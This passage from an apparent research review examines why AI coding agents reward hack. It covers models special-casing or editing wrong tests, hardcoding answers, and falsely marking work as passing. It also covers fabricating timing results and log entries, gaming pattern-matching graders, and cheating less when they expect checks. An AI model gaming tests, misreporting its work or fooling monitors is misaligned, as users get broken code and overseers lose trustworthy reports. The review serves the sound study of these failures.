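exploit rate = (1 − 0) × e × w = e × w.

When no honest solution can pass, every model needs a loophole to pass. If one model cheats more than another on the same impossible tasks, a mismatch between task difficulty and model capability can't explain the difference. The models must differ in how easily they find a loophole or how willing they are to use one.

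Impossible tasks also occur by accident. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly because faults in the original SWE-bench made some tasks impossible.

### Tests altered to contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) turned ordinary benchmark tasks into impossible ones by having Claude Sonnet 4 alter their tests in one of two ways. For a "one-off" task, it changed the expected answer in a single test, for example from 2 to 3. For a "conflicting" task, it kept the correct test and added a copy that expected a different answer. Since no honest solution can pass the altered tests, an agent's pass rate on these tasks is its cheating rate.

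The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems that EvilGenie also uses. Each task comes in both versions. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues dropped any altered task that the original developers' fix or the unrepaired code could still pass. They did not run this check on LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions. The agents could read and edit the tests, but were told not to edit them and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification.

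The models, all from 2025 or earlier, often cheated anyway. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 48% and o3 in 39%. The rates were closer on the conflicting tasks, at 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. GPT-4.1 cheated in only 13 runs on the conflicting tasks across two versions of the agent software, which implies a rate of about 2% if each version ran every task.

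Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Differences in the need to cheat can't explain either pattern, because no model can pass these tasks honestly. GPT-4.1's low cheating rate probably has little to do with its skill at finding loopholes, since editing a test takes almost no skill.

Some of these passes may result from misunderstandings. In one task, the specification gave a database setting's new name priority over its old one, but the altered test required the opposite. Opus 4.1 followed the test and described this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misread the task. Gabor and colleagues add that correcting a wrong test is arguably desirable, even if it means disobeying an instruction.

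### Limiting access and letting the agent stop

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, because an agent can't fit its program to a wrong answer it has never seen. It also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and kept agents from gaining by editing the tests. This helped most with models like Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing special cases for the test inputs, which read-only tests don't prevent.

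Some models cheat much less when they can give up on a task or ask for help. When Zhong and colleagues let the agent end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports a similar difference between models on three kinds of impossible task. The option to give up or skip a task strongly reduced exploits by models from OpenAI and xAI, but had no effect on exploits by the other models or slightly increased them.

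By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents resubmit after a failure increased cheating. Averaged over all models, the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

Stricter instructions reduced cheating most on the contest problems. With loose instructions, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting versions. The strictest instructions, which told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test, cut this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On SWE-bench, similar instructions only lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%, perhaps because contradictions are harder to notice in a large project than in a single function.

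### Results from 2026 models

Newer models differ even more. In October 2026, Ozer and Nti gave seven models 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one wrong one. For example, a function to detect palindromes had to ignore case and punctuation, but the wrong test required it to reject a well-known palindrome with capital letters and punctuation. They told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. They ran each model 120 times.

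| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs in which it edited the tests | Cheating runs that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Cheating rates ranged from 0% to 100% on tasks with the same honest solve rate, which is strong evidence that something besides a mismatch between task difficulty and model capability affects cheating. The tasks are easy and writing a special case for one input takes little skill, so the differences mostly reflect willingness to cheat. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, because two AI judges agreed that the agent's reasoning showed it had recognised the conflict in 97% of the cheating runs.

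Kimi K3 usually told the user that its program violated the specification and asked for the test to be corrected, so the user could easily repair the program. Gemini 3.6 Flash typically added a special case for the wrong test and reported that everything passed, so the user would have to discover the problem.

The cheating stopped when the instructions also said that the specification took priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in 280 runs with this addition, whereas the five that had cheated before did so in 88% of the comparable original runs. Ozer and Nti attribute the change to the stated priority. But the addition also gave the agents an honest way to finish the task, and it is unclear from the experiment which part mattered more.

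Willingness to cheat also varied with the wording of the prompt. Among the three cheating models in the original plan, telling the agent that it had already failed repeatedly and been criticised raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while threatening it with shutdown made no difference. Ozer and Nti made this comparison after seeing the data. Their planned test, which combined both kinds of pressure, found no significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

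The clean results for the two Claude models may not carry over to larger tasks. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers a test on the company's own impossible coding tasks, which the model attempted with tools similar to those in Claude Code. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card, gives a hack rate of 37.5% for Mythos Preview and 45.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Instructions against hacking lowered these rates to 20.0% and 37.5%. The 5.5 models are newer but faced simpler tasks, so it isn't clear how much they have improved.

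### Faulty tests in an ordinary benchmark

EvilGenie makes it possible to compare the same agents on sound and faulty tests. Nine of its 154 problems had tests that were wrong or too strict. Some of these tests broke the problem's own rules, while others accepted only one of several valid answers. In one problem, any pair of numbers that meets a condition is a correct answer. But for an input of 1, the grader accepts only 20250126 and 1, a pair that an honest program would have almost no chance of choosing.

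| Agent | Hardcoded answers, sound problems | Hardcoded answers, faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 of 145 (0.7%) | 4 of 9 (44.4%) |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 145 (2.1%) | 3 of 9 (33.3%) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 145 (0%) | 2 of 9 (22.2%) |

The nine faulty problems made up 6% of the benchmark but accounted for nine of the 13 cases of hardcoding. A few wrong tests can therefore produce most of the reward hacking that a benchmark records.

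The comparison has a selection bias because a problem was more likely to be counted as faulty if an agent had hacked it. GPT-5 identified seven of the nine faulty problems, but Gabor and colleagues found the other two while reviewing runs, mainly those flagged as possible hacks. Even if both of those problems are among the four on which Codex hardcoded answers, it also did so on two of the other seven, compared with one of 145 sound problems.

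Some of these problems can also be solved honestly. Some graders apply an unstated rule, such as accepting only the alphabetically first valid answer, and an agent could work out that rule from the tests and implement it properly. An agent that hardcodes the accepted pair of numbers still gives a valid answer for that input.

Gabor and colleagues suggest that this is why their rates are much higher than those in *ImpossibleBench*, where GPT-5 cheated on about 0% of the altered contest problems and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 5% when they had a full set of tools. Models may be more likely to hardcode a correct answer than a wrong one. But the instructions are at least as likely an explanation. *ImpossibleBench* told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, and GPT-5 cheated on most of the contest problems without that instruction.

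In the May 2026 revision, Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models in the same agent software. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones reward hacked less often, on both sound and faulty problems. Across all developers, rates of reward hacking showed no significant trend over time.

Gabor and colleagues caution that hacking may have moved to harder tasks. This concern applies mainly to the sound problems, where a stronger model has less need to cheat. Greater ability helps much less when the test itself is wrong, so the drop in hacking on the faulty problems suggests that Anthropic's newer models are less willing to cheat. The evidence is weak because there are only nine faulty problems.

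### More exploits on easy problems

Difficulty can reduce cheating when the agent must do most of the task to exploit a loophole. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models on 80 easy and 80 hard LiveCodeBench problems, changing one test in each so that it expected a wrong answer. The agent had three attempts and saw the expected and actual outputs after each failure. A run counted as an exploit only if the program passed every test, including the wrong one.

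The easy problems, but not the hard ones, were among the three settings with the highest average exploit rates, out of eight in the study. The other two were a multiple-choice exam that revealed which wrong answer would score well and a sales task with a quota. The order varied between models. Overall, Grok 4 exploited the tasks most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 exploited them least.

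This looks like evidence against mismatch, but the honest solve rate was zero on both sets. The scoring rule probably explains the difference. To pass every test, the agent had to solve the original problem as well as satisfy the wrong test. Writing out all the answers would often have been impossible, because the prompt cut long test inputs short. If r is the probability that the agent can pass all the correct tests, and v is the probability that it would then also fit its program to the wrong one, then

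exploit rate = r × v.

Suppose v is 0.5 on both sets. An agent that can pass the correct tests on 90% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones will have exploit rates of 45% and 20%. It is equally willing to cheat on both sets, but its attempts fail more often on the hard problems. Counting all attempts to fit the wrong test, including failed ones, would remove this effect.

Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern on SWE-bench, where models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. They suggest that an agent needs time to understand a difficult codebase even if it is only looking for a shortcut. The effect should be smaller for strong models. GPT-5 and o3, for example, cheated on most of the hard contest problems when their instructions were loose, although they had ten attempts and could see the tests.

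These results are compatible with the higher hack rates on harder games and terminal tasks. In those tasks, the agent could open a file containing the solution and skip the work, so greater difficulty gave it more reason to cheat without making cheating harder. On the altered contest problems, no honest solution could pass at any difficulty, so a harder problem gave the agent no additional reason to cheat, but it did make the exploit harder to complete.

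### Wrong tests and incomplete tests

A capable agent can honestly pass an incomplete set of tests, but no agent can honestly pass a test that contradicts the specification. Adding correct tests does not help, because the wrong one remains. Someone has to fix or remove the wrong test, or let the agent report the conflict without penalty.

The pass-rate gap can also be misleading when a test is wrong. Suppose a task has five visible tests, one of them wrong, and the held-out tests are correct and use other inputs. A correct program passes 80% of the visible tests and 100% of the held-out ones, so its gap is −0.20. If the agent adds a special case for the wrong test, the program violates the specification but passes every test, so its gap is zero and it looks better than the correct program. The gap would reveal a cruder change, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's removal of a whole rule from one program,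 because the held-out tests would check that rule on other inputs.

Wrong tests also make mismatch harder to measure. A low honest solve rate may mean that a task is too hard for the model, or that the task's tests reject correct work. OpenAI audited problems that o3 did not solve consistently and found faults in the tests or description of most of them. If the tasks that look hardest in a benchmark are also the most likely to have wrong tests, cheating will rise with measured difficulty even if difficulty itself has no effect on cheating.

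Running the reference solution does not always reveal such faults. In SWE-bench, the original developers wrote the tests for their own fix, so the fix passes even tests that check for details missing from the task description. Finding these faults requires comparing each test with the description.

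## What reinforcement learning teaches models about tests

A third explanation is that models cheat because their training rewarded cheating. On this view, a hard task or a weak test only brings out a habit the model already has. That would explain why cheating rates ranged from 0% to 100% across seven models given the same impossible tasks. If the explanation is right, a model should cheat more on the same tasks after RL post-training than before it, and the increase should depend on whether the training tasks had loopholes.

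### How a lucky exploit becomes a habit

In RL post-training on code, the model makes many attempts at each problem, the tests score them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. NIST warns that models can end up "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward". In one attempt out of hundreds or thousands, the model happens to pass the tests without solving the problem. Training then makes that exploit slightly more likely, so it appears in more attempts, which also score well and reinforce it further. If one trick works on many problems, the model may learn it as a general way to pass tests and use it on tasks that were not in its training.

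Difficulty affects how strongly training reinforces the exploit. A common method called GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem. An attempt with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The table shows three invented groups of 16 attempts. A pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and one attempt in each group passes by using a loophole.

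| Problem | Honest passes | Exploits | Failures | Advantage of each pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved honestly | 0 | 1 | 15 | 3.87 |
| Solved about half the time | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Nearly always solved | 14 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |

On a problem that the model never solves honestly, the exploit is the only source of reward, so it gets all of the reinforcement. On a problem that the model solves honestly half the time, the exploit gets less than a quarter as much, and each of the eight honest solutions gets as much as the exploit does.

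Developers often discard groups of attempts that all pass or all fail, because these carry no information. Xiaomi did this when training the model family in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), with 16 attempts per problem. The filter removes problems that are far too hard, but if one attempt passes through an exploit, the problem stays in training. Its group then has one pass and 15 failures, just like a hard problem that the model solved once. Xiaomi also built defences against reward hacking and used AI graders to judge more than the test results, so its own run may have avoided this.

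A mismatch between task difficulty and model capability could therefore matter both when the model learns to cheat and when it later meets a task it can't do. Training might even teach a model to cheat only when a task looks hard, because cheating increased its reward most on hard tasks.

### Comparing models before and after training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models. Developers had made the second model in each pair by training the first to reason, mostly with RL. In every pair, the reasoning model exploited its tasks more often, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The average exploitation rate rose in seven of the study's eight settings. It rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and roughly quadrupled (a 301% increase) in the coding settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the increase was largest in coding because developers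 do much of this training on code.

The fourfold rise probably overstates the increase in the models' tendency to cheat. Two of the three coding settings were the contest problems with one wrong test, where a more capable model completes more exploits even if it doesn't try to cheat more often. In the third setting, a data-entry task, the untrained models sometimes made too little progress to cheat. The smaller rise outside coding may be better evidence of a greater tendency to cheat, because several of those exploits take almost no skill. In one, the model reads that the grader will give the most points to a wrong answer on a multiple-choice question, and only has to pick that answer.

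The trained models also reason for longer, which could help them find loopholes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning separately by changing the reasoning setting of six models already trained with RL. All six exploited tasks more at the high setting than at the low one, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Longer reasoning therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between the pairs.

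The two versions of OLMo 3 had the smallest increase of any pair. The earlier version had already been trained on reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the RL-trained models in two other pairs, so it could have picked up some of their behavior before its own RL began.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports a wider gap, with DeepSeek-V3 using an exploit in 0.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models have the same architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, whereas R1-Zero went straight to RL. Thaman calls this a controlled comparison but accepts that the models differ in their whole post-training, not just in RL. V3's low rate could come as much from the good examples as from the absence of RL. The benchmark's doubtful sample sizes are another reason not to rely on the exact figures.

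RL does not always leave a model prone to cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also trained with RL, used no exploits on the benchmark's standard tasks. The outcome must also depend on what the training rewarded and what later training corrected. Developers rarely publish this information, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite one case in which Anthropic attributed special-casing by Claude Sonnet 3.7 at least partly to the model having been rewarded for it in training.

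### A loophole that every training run found

Training the same model with and without a loophole avoids mismatched pairs. In December 2025, researchers did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming. A function ran the tests, and in the version with the loophole, the model could replace that function with its own. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that the model could replace it.

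Before training, the model tried to replace the function in 0.09% of attempts. At that rate, only about one in 70 groups of 16 attempts would include a try. Yet the model discovered the loophole in every run, typically within 80 to 100 training steps. On new problems it then reward hacked about 79% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for the same model trained without the loophole. This comparison is strong evidence that rewarding an exploit can create the habit, because both cases used the same model and problems.

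In another 14% of its answers, the trained model solved the problem correctly and replaced the test function anyway. Mismatch may help explain how the model acquired this habit, but it can't explain why the model used the exploit when it already had a correct program. In some runs, correct solutions became rarer late in training. Once the model's own test function accepts everything, a correct program earns no more reward than a wrong one.

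The model rarely hacked when hacking earned no reward. When a perfect detector penalised each successful hack, the hack rate stayed near zero. Discarding the hacks instead of penalising them resulted in a rate of 0.9%, but the model still replaced the test function more and more often, because a correct answer with a replaced function still earned reward.

These runs mixed medium and hard problems, so they don't show how difficulty affected hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* varied difficulty, and hacking emerged in most runs on the easiest problems and in all runs on the hardest. Difficulty seems to make hacking more likely but not to be necessary for it.

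### Learning to cheat from another model's examples

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on an arithmetic game in which the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. The model received one file containing the puzzle and another containing the test, and could change both. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from RL alone. The others improved at the game, even though they could have cheated throughout training.

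Khalifa and colleagues then added a common preliminary step, training each model on a stronger model's solutions before RL. They used the 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which o4-mini had produced when it couldn't find an honest answer. The models still hardly cheated after this training, but most started to once RL began. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had resisted cheating without this step, ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B remained near zero.

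Here a stronger model cheated occasionally because it was stuck, and weaker models learned to cheat routinely from its examples. Keeping only examples that passed the tests could not prevent this, because the cheats passed too. Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats in a smaller set of 2,000 examples. With 10% or 20% cheats, hacking began sooner than with 5%, and in two of three models it also reached a higher level.

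The examples affected both how the models cheated and how often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test so it accepted anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned from RL alone, instead changed the target to a number it could reach. Both kinds of cheating come from training, but the second looks more like a way around a puzzle the model can't solve.

The experiment varied the examples, not the difficulty of the puzzles, and the course of training gives only a mixed hint about the role of difficulty. Some models started cheating when their honest scores stopped improving, as one would expect if they had run out of problems they could solve. Others abandoned correct solutions they were already producing. Khalifa and colleagues, who used an AI monitor to identify cheating on HumanEval, a set of ordinary Python problems, found that the cheating had also spread there from the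 game.

### Training runs where hacking barely spread

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that models trained with RL learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and tried many versions of RL on Qwen3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In one run, the measure of hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

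EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily extend a habit of hacking from one problem to another. It tested this by fine-tuning models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then giving them problems with 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b both found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, gpt-oss-20b still used about 25%, while Qwen3-32B used less than 5%.

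This seems to conflict with the LeetCode experiment, where an even smaller Qwen3 model learned to hack in every run. The number of loopholes could explain the difference. On LeetCode, the same trick worked on every problem, so each success made the model more likely to use it on the next one. With 26 kinds of exploit, succeeding with one does little to help with the others unless the model learns to look for flaws in general. EleutherAI's models may also have had less to gain from cheating because they could solve problems honestly, but EleutherAI doesn't report how hard the problems were for them.

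Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Developers who add new kinds of task to make their models more general could therefore also strengthen a general tendency to work out what the grader rewards. EleutherAI's runs used varied tasks but produced little hacking, perhaps because the models used the exploits too rarely at the start for a general strategy to earn much reward.

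### Following the grader instead of the user

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. To measure reward-seeking, they made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims. For example, one copy might learn that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while the other learns the reverse. If the copies' behavior then differs in line with the grader's supposed preferences, the model is following the grader.

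On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 chose the grader's preferred style more than earlier ones did, in small matters such as whether to put text in double quotation marks. Neither coverage nor mismatch can explain this trend, because the choice takes no skill and either style produces a working program. The model's response to documents about others, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little, which suggests that later versions were not just absorbing documents better in general.

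In another task, with higher stakes, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues compared two groups of copies of the model, one that believed the grader rewards completing the task and one that believed it rewards honesty.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
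|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

RL made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would earn reward, rather than simply making it more dishonest. When it believed the grader wanted honesty, the late version broke the promise less often than the early version.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward hack shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Learning particular exploits seems to make a model more attentive to graders in general, which links the small-model experiments with the o3 results. But the trend in o3 varied between evaluations, and these versions lacked the safety training that a company would normally add before release.

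### Looking for answers out of habit

Gui argues that models learn during training to search for existing bug fixes. Developers commonly build training tasks by copying an open-source project and returning it to its state before a bug was fixed. Unless they clean the copy properly, the later fix remains in the project's history, and a model that finds it passes the tests and earns the reward. Nearly every model searched for such fixes even in Gui's cleaned tasks, where there were none to find, so he calls the search a "learned shortcut" and not a sign of intelligence.

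Repeatedly searching a place with no answers does look more like a habit than a response to an available loophole. Gui also found that different models searched with similar sequences of commands, as they might if they had trained on similar tasks. However, programmers ordinarily read a project's history as part of their work, and models could have learned the commands from what people have written about them. Gui did not examine the models' training tasks, so his view remains a plausible inference.

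The searches clustered on certain tasks, which Gui attributes to difficulty. A habit learned in training would explain this clustering only if training had tied it to hard problems. If leaked fixes had earned reward mostly on problems that the models could not otherwise solve, the models would have learned to search when a problem seemed hard. Gui's results therefore fit a combination of the two causes, in which training teaches the models the shortcut and difficulty prompts them to use it.

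### Whether training explains the newest models' low rates

Cawley's TechRadar article *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (6 December 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The report is almost certainly the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched that week. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's reward-hacking test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from the Ukrainian news story *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

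| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The headlines compare OpenAI and Anthropic with their rivals, not with their own earlier models, so they don't establish that cheating has fallen. Older results come from different tests. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on AISI's security tests in July, gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 runs per model, differences this small could be chance. The two Claude models in those tests had rates of 9.1% and 7.8%. A drop from about 12% to about 1% within a few months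 would be remarkable, but AISI's security puzzles and Gray Swan's scenarios may differ greatly in how much they encourage cheating. Rogero reviewed the evidence in September and found many cases from 2026 that looked deliberate.

Ability could account for some of the differences between models, because a model that can do a task honestly has less need of a loophole. But some of Gray Swan's scenarios seem to test restraint more than skill. In one that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Leaving that file alone takes little skill. Lack of ability also seems unlikely to explain why Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in more than half of their runs, since Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary.

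Training is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the gap, and the results on the impossible Python tasks support this. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated on those tasks, even though greater ability could not have helped them pass honestly. Gray Swan's rates can't show which part of training made the difference. The companies may have removed loopholes from their training tasks, penalised exploits, or added safety training afterwards. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by testing versions of one model from before and after each step, and measuring how often each version can complete the scenarios honestly.

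A low rate could also mean that a model has learned how to behave in this kind of test. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 recognised a choice between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test, then wrote the code the user wanted. They warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model believes the grader rewards, not its interest in the reward.

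## What the agent expects to be checked and accepted

A fourth explanation of reward hacking is that an agent's decision to use a loophole it has found depends on what it expects anyone to check, what it thinks will count as success, and what it believes other agents have got away with. In the simple formula for the exploit rate, these beliefs affect w, the willingness to use a loophole. If this explanation is right, changing the beliefs should change how often the agent cheats, even if the model, the task and the tests stay the same.

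### A disabled test that came back

In August 2026, researchers tested this on a realistic programming job. An agent had to make the charts on a web dashboard load in under 150 milliseconds, down from about 250, without changing how they looked. Most models manage this about one time in three. The agent had a script that measured both speed and appearance, but the project's own automatic test of these requirements was not working, and any work the agent marked as ready would go into the main code without human review. The instructions were to mark the work as ready if it met the time limit and otherwise to undo it.

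In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 143 milliseconds by changing how the charts were coloured, after which only 7.7% of the output matched the original. It noted that nothing enforced the match and marked the work as ready. The researchers restarted the run many times from just before this decision. In some of these reruns, they added a notice that the disabled test was running again and that the work had to pass it, and the false claims of success disappeared. A control notice that the test was still disabled had little effect, so the change was not just a response to being reminded of the test.

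Difficulty can't explain the difference, because all the continuations started from the same work on the same task. Better feedback can't explain it either, because the agent's own script had been checking both requirements and the agent already knew that its charts failed.

The researchers chose this run because the model cheated in it, which happened in only 2 of 77 runs. The result therefore shows that a belief about checking can cause a false claim of success, but not how often it does, and the researchers claim no more than that. When they blocked the model from writing that nothing enforced the match, cheating fell from 53 of 82 continuations to 40 of 77, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.105).

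### When the agent can't tell whether it has failed

The same notice had no such effect on another run of the dashboard task. Heavy load on the machine had made the timing script unreliable, with readings between 164 and 811 milliseconds. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw a reading below the 150-millisecond limit, but it added up some partial measurements, concluded that the true time must be under the limit, and marked the work as ready. It did this in 73 of 96 continuations without the notice and in 55 of 57 with it. It reasoned that it could try again if the test failed.

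Expecting a check seems to deter an agent that knows its work will fail, but not one that has convinced itself the work might pass. Thaman gave a related explanation for why exploits jumped at the first step that agents could not check for themselves. When the researchers deliberately made the timing script unreliable, false claims of success became more than ten times as common.

In 38 of 100 continuations, DeepSeek V4 Pro reported a timing script result that it had never obtained. This differs from submitting uncertain work to a real test, which is not cheating if the agent admits the uncertainty.

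### Graders that the agent thinks it can fool

The kind of grader also matters. In another task from the same research, the agent had to write a script that checks a project for type errors, such as text where the code expects a number, and blocks any new change while errors remain. The project already contained 258 type errors. DeepSeek V4 Pro left them unfixed in 69 of 100 runs, typically writing a script that checked only the files in the current change.

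The researchers then announced that a grader would review the script. Shortcuts fell less when the grader was a simple pattern-matching program than when it was a senior engineer. With the pattern-matching program, the model often guessed what text the program would look for, included it, and still avoided the full check.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b adapted in a similar way in a number-guessing game with the answer stored in a file. Cheating dropped sharply when the instructions said that a grader would review every command, but not when they said the grader would review the log of guesses, which the model could edit. In the second case, the model cheated in 45 of 94 runs, compared with 41 of 98 without any review, and in 26 of those 45 runs it added invented guesses to the log. A check that the agent expects to fool may change how it cheats without making it cheat less.

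### All-or-nothing scoring

An agent's idea of success also depends on the scoring rule. The researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to write a function that detects prime numbers. The task was impossible, in the style of *ImpossibleBench*, because one of its six tests wrongly required that 7 not be prime. The model could read how its score was calculated. Under one rule, the score was the share of tests passed, so an honest program scored 5/6. Under the other, the score was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Hardcoding was more than ten times as common under the all-or-nothing rule.

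The tests and the honest solve rate were the same under both rules, so neither coverage nor mismatch explains the difference. A simple calculation suggests why the rule might matter. Let h be the score that the agent expects from honest work, and d the probability, in the agent's view, that someone will catch the exploit. If an exploit that someone catches earns nothing, cheating has the higher expected score when

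1 − d > h.

Under the all-or-nothing rule h is 0, so cheating has the higher expected reward unless the agent is certain of being caught. With partial credit h is 5/6, so cheating has the higher expected reward only if d is below 1/6. The inequality also shows that belief and mismatch overlap, because an agent that thinks a task is too hard has a low h.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did not follow this calculation closely. Smaller partial credit led, if anything, to less hardcoding, although the calculation predicts more. The researchers suggest that with fewer tests, the wrong one may have looked like a trap. The model seems to have distinguished total failure from partial failure without weighing the exact amounts of credit. The set-up was also contrived, since the model could neither correct the test nor ask about it. Letting it ask the user a question cut hardcoding from 12.2% to 0.4%.

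Most of these results come from DeepSeek V4 Pro, and other models may respond differently.

### Notices that someone will look

A more direct way to change the agent's expectations is to tell it that someone will review its work. In half of the runs on their impossible Python tasks, Ozer and Nti included a notice that a human auditor would review every file change. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the notice and 26 of 60 with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate fell from 97% to 75%. The rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly changed, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time with or without the notice. The planned test, which left out Kimi and Gemini, found no significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

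DeepSeek V4 Pro changed its behavior when the dashboard test was restored, but not in response to the auditor. One possible reason is that the restored test determined whether the work would be accepted, while the auditor would look only after the task, and under the instructions passing all the tests was still enough for acceptance. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

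The effect of a notice may not depend on the model expecting to be caught. On the same 60 impossible tasks in *Truthgate*, adding one sentence to the instructions cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's cheating from 22 tasks to between 1 and 8, depending on the sentence. The most effective sentence told the model not to special-case the tests and didn't mention an observer.

Plain instructions have not always worked so well. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 still cheated in most of its 20 attempts at one optimisation task after METR added instructions not to cheat. The model probably did not misunderstand what the user wanted, since it answered no all ten times METR asked whether one of its plans for cheating fitted the user's intention.

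### Seeing the scoring code

In the same June 2025 post, METR also compared o3's behaviour on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, an early version of o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it did so more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it reward hacked in every run.

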